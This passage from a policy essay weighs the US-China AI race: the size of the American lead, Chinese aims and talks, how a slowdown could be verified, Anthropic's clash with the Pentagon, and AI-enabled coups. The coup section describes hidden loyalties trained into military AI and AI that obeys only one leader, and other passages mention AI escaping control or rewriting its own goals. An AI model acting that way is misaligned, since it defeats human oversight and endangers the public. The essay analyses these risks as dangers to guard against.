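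The most serious objection is that AI may soon speed up its own development, which could turn a small gap into a large one. If research on both sides became twice as fast, a lead of seven months would represent twice as much progress. CNAS (2025) expects the American advantage in compute to reinforce itself in this way. But CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers are locking in gains from American models just as AI may begin to accelerate research. The Chinese company MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped train itself. A country that slowed down just before such an acceleration might lose far more than the table suggests, especially if a rival with slightly better AI could do research much faster. Parrack's figure of 1.9 doesn't cover that case, since it is based on equally capable AI on both sides.

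It is unclear whether the acceleration has begun. In August 2026 IFP noted that Anthropic's Mythos models were above the earlier trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch's independent measurements showed no recent speedup. IFP suggested preparing for pacing without starting it. The government would define which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and companies that did that research would have an incentive to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Progress under such a rule might still be faster than it is today. Waiting would avoid giving up months of lead for a danger that never appears, but it works only if someone notices the acceleration before it has gone too far.

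Other Chinese strengths seem less important over the year or two that a slowdown might last. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but needs chips to use it for AI. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that measuring the lead better wouldn't give them one, because their idea of a safe lead depends on how threatening they think China is.

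## What is China aiming for, and would it agree to slow down?

The size of the lead Americans want depends on what they think China would do if it caught up. The Chinese government's plans mostly focus on using AI in factories, hospitals and public services, while several Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Outsiders have to infer how far the government shares that ambition.

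### State plans and company ambitions

The government's main policy is AI Plus, which the State Council issued in August 2025. It set a target for new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for how widely people use AI, so China could meet them with models a year behind the best American ones. When Xi called for mastering high-end chips in April 2025, he also stressed practical applications.

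The government spreads its money widely too. In March 2025 officials announced a venture fund that they hoped would attract almost 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, for quantum technology and hydrogen storage as well as AI. That is about $7 billion a year, less than a third of what Scott Alexander expected OpenAI to spend on training its next major model. A few weeks earlier, Alibaba alone had promised more than twice the fund's yearly amount.

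The companies have higher ambitions. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI, which he thought might take two, five or ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it his company's foremost goal in early 2025, though Robin Li of Baidu had said the year before that it was more than a decade away. Big goals help a company recruit researchers and raise money, so these statements aren't strong evidence of what the companies are building. But they suggest that the premise of a rival also seeking AGI is true of some Chinese companies, even if it is false of the government. If one of those companies succeeded, the Communist Party would be very unlikely to leave the technology under private control.

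Specialists who read Chinese sources disagree about whether the government mainly wants applications of AI. Those who think it does can point to AI Plus, and to the lack of any concerted move to gather the country's best chips into a few projects. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to a technology whose Chinese name can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or, more modestly, "general-purpose AI". William Hannas and colleagues at CSET have argued that Chinese institutes are pursuing general intelligence by routes other than large language models, such as AI modeled on the brain. Such research exists, but it is far from an all-out national effort. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That seems right on the public evidence, though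 it could quickly go out of date, because Beijing could redirect its companies' chips.

CSET researchers reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that China's military was buying from private companies and universities as well as from state-owned arms makers. These purchases don't settle what China is aiming for, but Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the military wants AI to help it decide faster and act before its adversaries do. A Chinese lead could therefore be a military problem for the United States even if nobody in Beijing is planning for AGI.

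### What American policy has changed

Beijing's 2017 plan shows that it wanted its own chip industry well before the 2022 export controls. Since then it has become willing to turn down good American chips to build that industry. In November 2026 Bessent said that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 were still few and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

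China's refusal to buy the American chips is modest evidence that it isn't sprinting to AGI, since a government that wanted the most capable models as soon as possible would probably have bought them. But Beijing may also distrust American hardware because Washington wants to check where exported chips end up.

China's mineral controls are more clearly a response to American policy. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted rare earths in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, and went much further that October, after Washington extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The two governments suspended the October measures in a truce. Yet a year later, Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States were still about 75 percent below their pre-control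 level, according to a CSIS figure in HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

Beijing's reported warning to AI leaders against traveling to the United States was partly a response to American behavior. Officials were said to fear that executives would reveal secrets and that Washington might have them detained, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at American request.

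American policy probably made Beijing more suspicious and better prepared for a trade fight, and both changes affect what it might agree to. But none of this shows that American policy made China want AGI.

### "The same Cold War mentality"

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 and Trump's officials rejected the idea, Chinese commentators saw little difference between the two sides. An institute director at Fudan University made their argument most fully in an opinion article in the state-run Global Times. He wrote that some Americans want to speed up to outpace China, while others want to slow down to keep their advantage over it. He argued that both groups treat Chinese progress as a threat in itself, and called this "the same Cold War mentality".

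He expected either course to fail. Speeding up to overwhelm a rival increases the pressure to deploy first, and the anxiety makes careful assessment harder. Slowing down to preserve an advantage won't win equal participation or lasting trust from the country left behind. In both cases, fear of being overtaken leads to more controls, which create more mistrust. He wanted governments to judge security by what systems can do and how people use them, and to apply the same standards to every country. He also asked Washington not to make holding China back a condition of governing AI.

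*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), another Global Times article, quotes Li Yong, a trade researcher, who called the slowdown appeal a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going. In November a China Daily editorial complained that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

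The argument describes Amodei's plan fairly accurately, since he wants the United States to stay ahead and wants tighter chip controls. It explains less well why he wants to slow down. Slowing down alone would shrink the American lead, so it would preserve American dominance only if controls or an agreement also held China back. Ma's prediction also did badly, since OpenAI had already paused some training and Anthropic later delayed its next model. The Fudan director accepted that advanced models pose security risks, but the analysts Qi quoted did not address whether those risks might justify slowing down.

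Chinese technologists did discuss the danger. According to *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026), Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese developers can't yet perceive the risks American developers report and should build faster. Huawei sells the chips they would use, so Xu has a commercial interest in their building faster. But he may be right that they can't yet see the risks. If dangerous behavior appears only in the most capable models, developers who are months behind will see it months later. A bigger American lead would then give Chinese developers less first-hand evidence of the danger, which is a problem for anyone who wants both that lead and Chinese help with safety.

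At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, senior Chinese advisers again rejected calls to slow down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said "development is paramount" and China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

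Their proposals were closer to Amodei's position than their rejection of it suggests. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong cited civil aviation as an example of strict safety rules that allow innovation, and called for mandatory incident reports. Amodei has also used aviation as a model and asked for incident reports. The panel's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, raised the difficulty that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross a limit. If so, Gao's rule against specific dangerous systems might work only if developers also moved slowly enough to notice one.

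### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, helped lead the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

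That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful, since Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. But neither country had to give up a capability it wanted, and the leaders announced no way to check compliance.

The talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments published nearly identical accounts of their agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House account uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese account uses "AI", so the agreement was not about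 AI far beyond human ability.

Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Fudan director had proposed something similar in his article, along with sharing information on major risks and preventing malicious use. So US officials and a Chinese critic were already close to agreeing on a modest agenda.

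The chip dispute returned on November 16, when the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could use them remotely. The rule exempted companies based in the United States. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but the meeting went ahead.

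Afterward Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. This would be broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the meeting includes it, and China's summary has only a general line about keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that American officials have not explained what counts as human involvement. It could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only the operation as a whole. Until the governments agree on a definition, either could claim that almost any use of AI complies.

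It is unclear what has happened to the September agreement since then. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for November 27. In early December, the South China Morning Post wrote that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. The same men run the AI talks and the trade talks, so a dispute over chips or soybeans can easily delay the AI talks. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027.

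### Would a bigger American lead help?

Anthropic expects Beijing to negotiate more seriously with a country that is far ahead. The Chinese commentators and some Western critics reply that no rival will accept a freeze that leaves it behind.

The record gives little support to Anthropic's view. Epoch calculates that the American lead reached 14 months in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks. That lead is within the range Anthropic hopes for by 2028, but the talks produced nothing. The most concrete agreement so far came in September 2026, two months after Kimi K3 had seemed to bring China nearly level.

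Three or four meetings can't prove that a smaller lead works better, because too much else had changed by 2026. The two countries had a trade truce to protect, Trump wanted successful summits, and there had just been an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The officials in Geneva also didn't have Epoch's later measurements, and they may have cared more about chips, where the United States was far ahead on both occasions.

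Anthropic could also say that the United States has never really used its lead to bargain. American officials have treated safety and competition as separate issues. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the contest for supremacy, and that American companies needed to stay ahead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. If Washington won't trade chips for Chinese restraint, it's hard to see how its advantage in chips would lead to any. But Anthropic's 2028 paper doesn't propose such a trade.

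The critics' prediction is also untested, because nobody has asked China to stop at its present level. The closest historical parallel supports it. In 1964, when the United States had far more long-range missiles, President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries agreed to limits in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up. Parity was not the only reason, since satellites had made missiles easier to count by then, but the Soviets had an obvious reason to reject a freeze that would have kept them behind. A middle position would be the kind of pact Stafford and Trager modeled, in which the leader shares other technology in return for the follower's restraint.

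China may also be content to talk without deciding much. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Xi's goal at the year's three summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Delay would suit a country that is behind and expects its chip industry to get stronger with time. Beijing's willingness to meet is therefore weak evidence that it would slow down, though it might still accept some limits.

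The evidence suggests that China would probably accept measures that require it to give up little, whatever the size of the American lead. It would probably reject a slowdown that came with permanent chip controls. Nobody knows whether it would accept a slowdown that treated both countries equally, since no American government has offered one.

### What checking a slowdown would require

The most detailed proposal of that kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, first published in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led jointly by the United States and China, which would be the first members of the council that runs it. They admit that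 the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but they think the halt is worth that loss.

They also explain why a halt by one country wouldn't be enough. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but no others did, another might reach the frontier in a couple of years.

Their limits depend on how many calculations developers use to train a model. Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would be illegal, and anything between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so nobody could legally train it again, although people could go on using models that already exist. Governments would enforce the limits in four ways:

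1. Find the existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.
2. Track the new ones. This is feasible because only a few companies can make advanced chips.
3. Check what the chips are doing. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to data centers to tell whether chips are training new models or just running old ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspectors.
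4. Restrict some research. Better algorithms get more ability from the same number of calculations, so a limit on training alone would gradually become useless.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 running at half its top speed on low-precision arithmetic does about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. At that rate, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach the illegal level but only about a week to reach the level that requires approval. The rule would make a single hidden cluster too slow to build a banned model, but it would do much less to stop small experiments. A government could also try to connect many small clusters, so inspectors would need to find most of the chips.

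The research limits look hardest to enforce, because a few people can work out a new algorithm in an office, whereas a data center needs a building and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues want governments to draw on their experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research, but AI research is spread across many more companies and universities. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, that inspections could leak secrets, and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

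Each country would give up less under an agreement to slow down, as Amodei proposes, than under a halt, but a slowdown might be harder to check. Any large new training run would violate a halt, but a slowdown would allow some runs, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The countries would also have to update the limits as algorithms improved. A cap on each country's total compute would be simpler, but both sides would still have to reveal where their chips are.

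American chip controls make an agreement to slow down harder to verify in some ways. Tracking new chips is practical because production is concentrated in a few places, mostly among American allies. The more China relies on its own factories, the less outsiders can learn from the records of Nvidia and its suppliers. Chinese companies that use smuggled chips or rented data centers also have a reason to hide chips that an inspector would later need to find. But the controls leave China with fewer chips to hide, and loosening them would help verification only if buyers agreed to have their chips monitored.

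The dialogue the two governments have already agreed to could start with much smaller steps. Gong suggested that they first settle what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, thinks they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither step would slow anyone down much, but each government would learn whether the other reports its failures honestly, which it would want to know before letting inspectors into its data centers.

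## Does a lead for the United States mean a lead for democratic values?

In a democracy, voters can remove their government, courts can overrule it, and citizens can criticize it without fear of prison. An American lead in AI could protect these checks on government in at least four ways: through the rules companies must follow, the behavior developers train into their models, decisions about who may use the models, and military power. Being ahead matters a good deal for access and military power, but much less for rules and training.

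### How a country's values could enter AI

A government can regulate the AI that people use on its territory whether or not its companies lead. China was behind the United States in 2023 when it required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and banned output that incites people to subvert state power. A technical standard issued the next year set out how companies should test their models for compliance. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those, so it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

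A country can write its values into rules without a lead in AI. A lead doesn't guarantee that it will, since the leading country may decide to have few rules, as Sacks and Cruz recommend.

There is good evidence that models from different countries behave differently. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but academics have found a similar pattern. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put political questions about China to Chinese and foreign models, and the Chinese ones refused to answer far more often. American models have a slant too. A Cornell-led team gave five OpenAI models questions from international values surveys, and the models' answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and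 Protestant European countries. This Western outlook overlaps with a democratic one but isn't identical to it.

None of this requires a lead, because a developer that is months behind can train its values into a model just as firmly. A lead doesn't guarantee more users either, as the popularity of Chinese open models shows. People can also retrain an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

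A lead matters more for deciding who gets to use AI. Anthropic can refuse to serve Chinese-owned companies, but this only hurts them if nobody else offers something as good. A lead is therefore almost necessary for denying access to be effective, but it isn't enough to protect democracy, because the leader can still sell access to an autocrat who pays well.

A lead matters most in military power, since a democracy that others can defeat or coerce may not stay democratic. But a moderate lead would mainly protect countries that are already democratic. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, points out that several powers with comparable AI could each be safe from the others and still repress their own people, who would have no such AI to defend themselves. If so, an American lead of a year or two wouldn't free anyone in China. To stop repression there, the United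 States would need something closer to dominance, the outcome Beijing would be most likely to fight to prevent.

### Surveillance in Xinjiang

China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, is the best evidence for preferring that democracies lead in AI. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and picks out people to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the system's police app and reported in 2019 that ordinary behavior, such as using a lot of electricity or not socializing with neighbors, could attract attention.

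That year, journalists published an internal Chinese bulletin with figures for one week in June 2017. The system had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their term for the internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's conduct in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity.

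The system was fairly crude and needed a great many police officers to run it. Amodei fears what a government could do without that limit. A powerful AI could read billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Today's autocracies also depend on people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse.

Americans have more protection from government surveillance, although it can take years to work. The National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records stayed secret until newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. A federal appeals court then ruled the program illegal, and Congress ended it in 2015. Chinese newspapers and courts could not have exposed the system in Xinjiang or ruled it illegal.

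The surveillance system in Xinjiang is a strong reason not to want China's government to dominate the world through AI, but it is weaker evidence that an American lead prevents such abuses. Chinese officials built it while China was well behind in AI. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American technology companies had played a large part in designing and building China's surveillance systems.

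### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the American military fell out over how the military could use Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, the dispute began that September, during negotiations over putting Claude on the department's own AI platform. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

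In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained on February 26 why he objected to AI surveillance of Americans and to autonomous weapons. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. He thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. His objection to autonomous weapons was more practical, that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He said that these weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and he offered to help make the AI more reliable.

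The department said it had no interest in illegal surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses to allow. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described Anthropic's restrictions more broadly than Amodei had. He said they ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

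Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force the company to remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

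Hegseth carried out the first threat. On March 3 he formally found that Claude was a risk, and his department ordered Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use the products in work for the department.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on August 27. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She held that enforcing a contract in good faith was neither, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the department had kept seeking a contract after announcing its measures and the government was discussing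 how to use the company's new Mythos model.

The federal appeals court in Washington, however, ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He noted that Claude had already refused some requests from government users, and thought the department could reasonably worry that a defense system built on it might "fail to engage". He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

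Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had written the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official security threat.

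Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. The same day, Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models during the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

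The dispute gives some support to both sides of the values argument. Anthropic publicly refused its own country's military, sued the government and won one of its two cases. It then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It's hard to imagine a Chinese company doing any of that without being punished. But the appeals court let a democratic government blacklist a company for setting a limit meant to protect citizens from surveillance. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller company might have given in.

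There is also a democratic case for the department. Americans elected Trump, not Amodei, and a company that could veto lawful military operations would have a good deal of power without answering to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. The democratic case is stronger for weapons than for domestic surveillance, where the government wants fewer limits on what it may do to the people it answers to. For both, a company's terms of service are weak protection because the department can buy from another supplier, whereas a law would bind the department and all its suppliers.

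### Data centers in the Gulf

American companies are also helping to build some of the world's largest AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, undemocratic monarchies that imprison critics. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United States and the Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined the Emirati company G42 in planning the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia founded an AI company, Humain, and ordered Nvidia chips. That November, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each to G42 and Humain.

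OpenAI made the Abu Dhabi project the first in a program to help countries build "democratic AI", although Abu Dhabi is a monarchy. A better argument for the deals is that Huawei would otherwise supply the Gulf, and that American companies will run much of the equipment and gain computing power from it. The deals may well help the American lead, but the conditions the Commerce Department announced were about security and reporting. Those conditions help keep chips away from China and do little to protect people from surveillance by the local police.

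Amodei accepts that such data centers could help democracies compete with China, but advises against putting very large ones where the rule of law is weak, because a government could seize them and use the AI inside, although it could not easily build better models itself. His company, Anthropic, also has a financial interest in the Gulf. In a 2025 memo obtained by WIRED, he explained to staff why Anthropic would seek money from the region, writing that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company that September.

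### How a small group could take power

In practice, a country's lead in AI belongs to whoever controls the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three dangers this could pose inside a democracy. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government and military later adopt. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

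People who try to seize power have always needed others to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end it within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. A drone army would hold back only if someone had designed it to refuse illegal orders.

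A longer American lead does nothing to prevent this and may make it worse. The group's advantage would depend on how far its AI was ahead of the AI available to everyone else, including courts, Congress, rival companies and foreign governments. If one company or one secret government project held the whole American lead, a longer lead would leave fewer people able to resist. Having several competing companies is safer in this respect, but competition also makes each less able to slow down. The race with China gives officials a reason to merge the companies' work and keep it secret, as Aschenbrenner expected them to.

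All of this concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. Present models couldn't replace an army, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar can't show how likely a coup is. But the safeguards they recommend, such as outside checks for hidden loyalties and military AI that refuses to help with a coup, would take years to put in place.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei accepts much of this criticism. He ranks the groups he fears might use AI to seize power, and puts democracies that are competitive in AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party. Non-democratic countries with large data centers come third and AI companies fourth. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He says democracies should use AI for defense "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

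He considers using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy harder to judge, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main worry about the weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants the worst abuses to become an international taboo and thinks some should count as crimes against humanity.

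When the essay came out, critics pointed to Anthropic's own Pentagon contract, as The Decoder noted. A month later Amodei refused the department's terms, which suggests that he meant at least part of it. In June Amodei proposed laws that would put his limits on firmer ground:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures as well as commanders. A judge or a legal panel might control an off switch.
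- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, even for law enforcement.
- It could no longer buy Americans' data in bulk and analyze it for surveillance.
- Anyone facing a government prosecution or penalty could use AI at least as capable as the government's.

These are better than his general rule, which a government would interpret for itself. But his support for an American lead doesn't depend on them. During the dispute he offered to keep supplying the military under his two exceptions for as long as it needed, and he has asked for tighter chip controls whether or not Congress limits surveillance. If the lead grows and the laws never pass, his plan produces the powerful and poorly supervised government that he ranks second among his fears. He would probably reply that China is the worse danger and won't wait for Congress. That is a reasonable ranking of dangers,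 but it means the lead itself doesn't protect democracy at home.

### People outside the coalition

Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would also leave most people without a say. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, estimated that 72 percent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. That includes India, but even if India were counted as a democracy, the figure would be about 54 percent. AI built by the coalition would affect these people's jobs and security, and if it escaped human control, it would endanger them as much as anyone.

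Members might not have much influence either. American law governs nearly all the leading companies outside China, and Germans can't vote out an American president. The Diffusion Rule put Poland, Portugal and India in its restricted second tier, although all three hold competitive elections.

Amodei replies that the coalition would admit any country willing to meet its standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. He also wants to make staying outside less and less attractive. A poor country might therefore join mainly because it needed the chips, and then have to follow standards that richer countries had written.

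Giving every government a vote wouldn't fully solve the problem, because an autocrat doesn't speak for the people he rules. The coalition could still make the process fairer, without giving up its chips, by letting outsiders help set the rules on dangers that cross borders, such as engineered diseases or AI that nobody can control.

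## What the claim has done to safety rules and company promises

If the claim makes Americans less careful, the effect should appear in the rules governments repeal or weaken and the promises companies take back. Both have happened several times since 2024, often accompanied by talk of China. But companies also dislike rules because they cost money, and many Republicans distrust regulation of any industry, so any of these decisions might have gone the same way without a Chinese rival.

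### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the fullest argument that the claim has weakened safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. Governments that hold this belief try to win the AI race first and write rules later. If their rivals reason the same way, every country ends up with powerful AI and few safeguards.

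Abiri argues that dropping rules would help a country win the AI race only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and getting AI first with little oversight makes the country safer overall. He doesn't dispute that there is a race.

Abiri challenges the first assumption with Arena scores, on which the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Those percentages, like the later figure of 2.7 percent, mean little, and Chinese developers are still months behind by Epoch's measure. Abiri is right that no single advance stays exclusive for long, but that doesn't mean the leader will lose its place.

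Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes mostly from other industries. For example, after Congress began reforming drug approval in 1992, the Food and Drug Administration's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9, even as approvals rose. But 9.9 months is still longer than the lead Sacks claims for the United States, so the example also supports Sacks's case against an "FDA for AI". Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's Ernie chatbot for about six months. This is a good answer to the complaint that China has no rules, but it also suggests that approval before release can be slow.

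Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis cost banks over $50 billion a year. He concludes that the design of a rule matters far more than whether there is one.

His answer to the third assumption is stronger. Oversight can make cyberattacks, engineered diseases and uncontrolled AI less likely, and a country that drops oversight is exposed to all three dangers, including from its own models.

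Abiri's method shows more clearly that the argument is popular than that it changed anything. He collects statements by officials and companies, such as Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He finds a similar attitude in the Chinese government, which in 2023 dropped a licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI but kept security assessments and controls on political content. The government may have dropped the requirement because it wanted to move faster or because it found licensing impractical. Finding out whether the argument about a race mattered requires looking at particular decisions and the other reasons people had for them.

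### The repeal of Biden's order

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training very large models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A week later, after the release of DeepSeek's R1, Sacks wrote that Trump had been right, because the order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

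But the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its platform of July 2024, six months before R1. The party complained there that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and didn't mention China in that passage. Trump would very likely have revoked the order anyway, but the claim gave his advisers a better public argument for doing so.

### California's vetoed bill

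SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut down their models and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if they caused serious harm.

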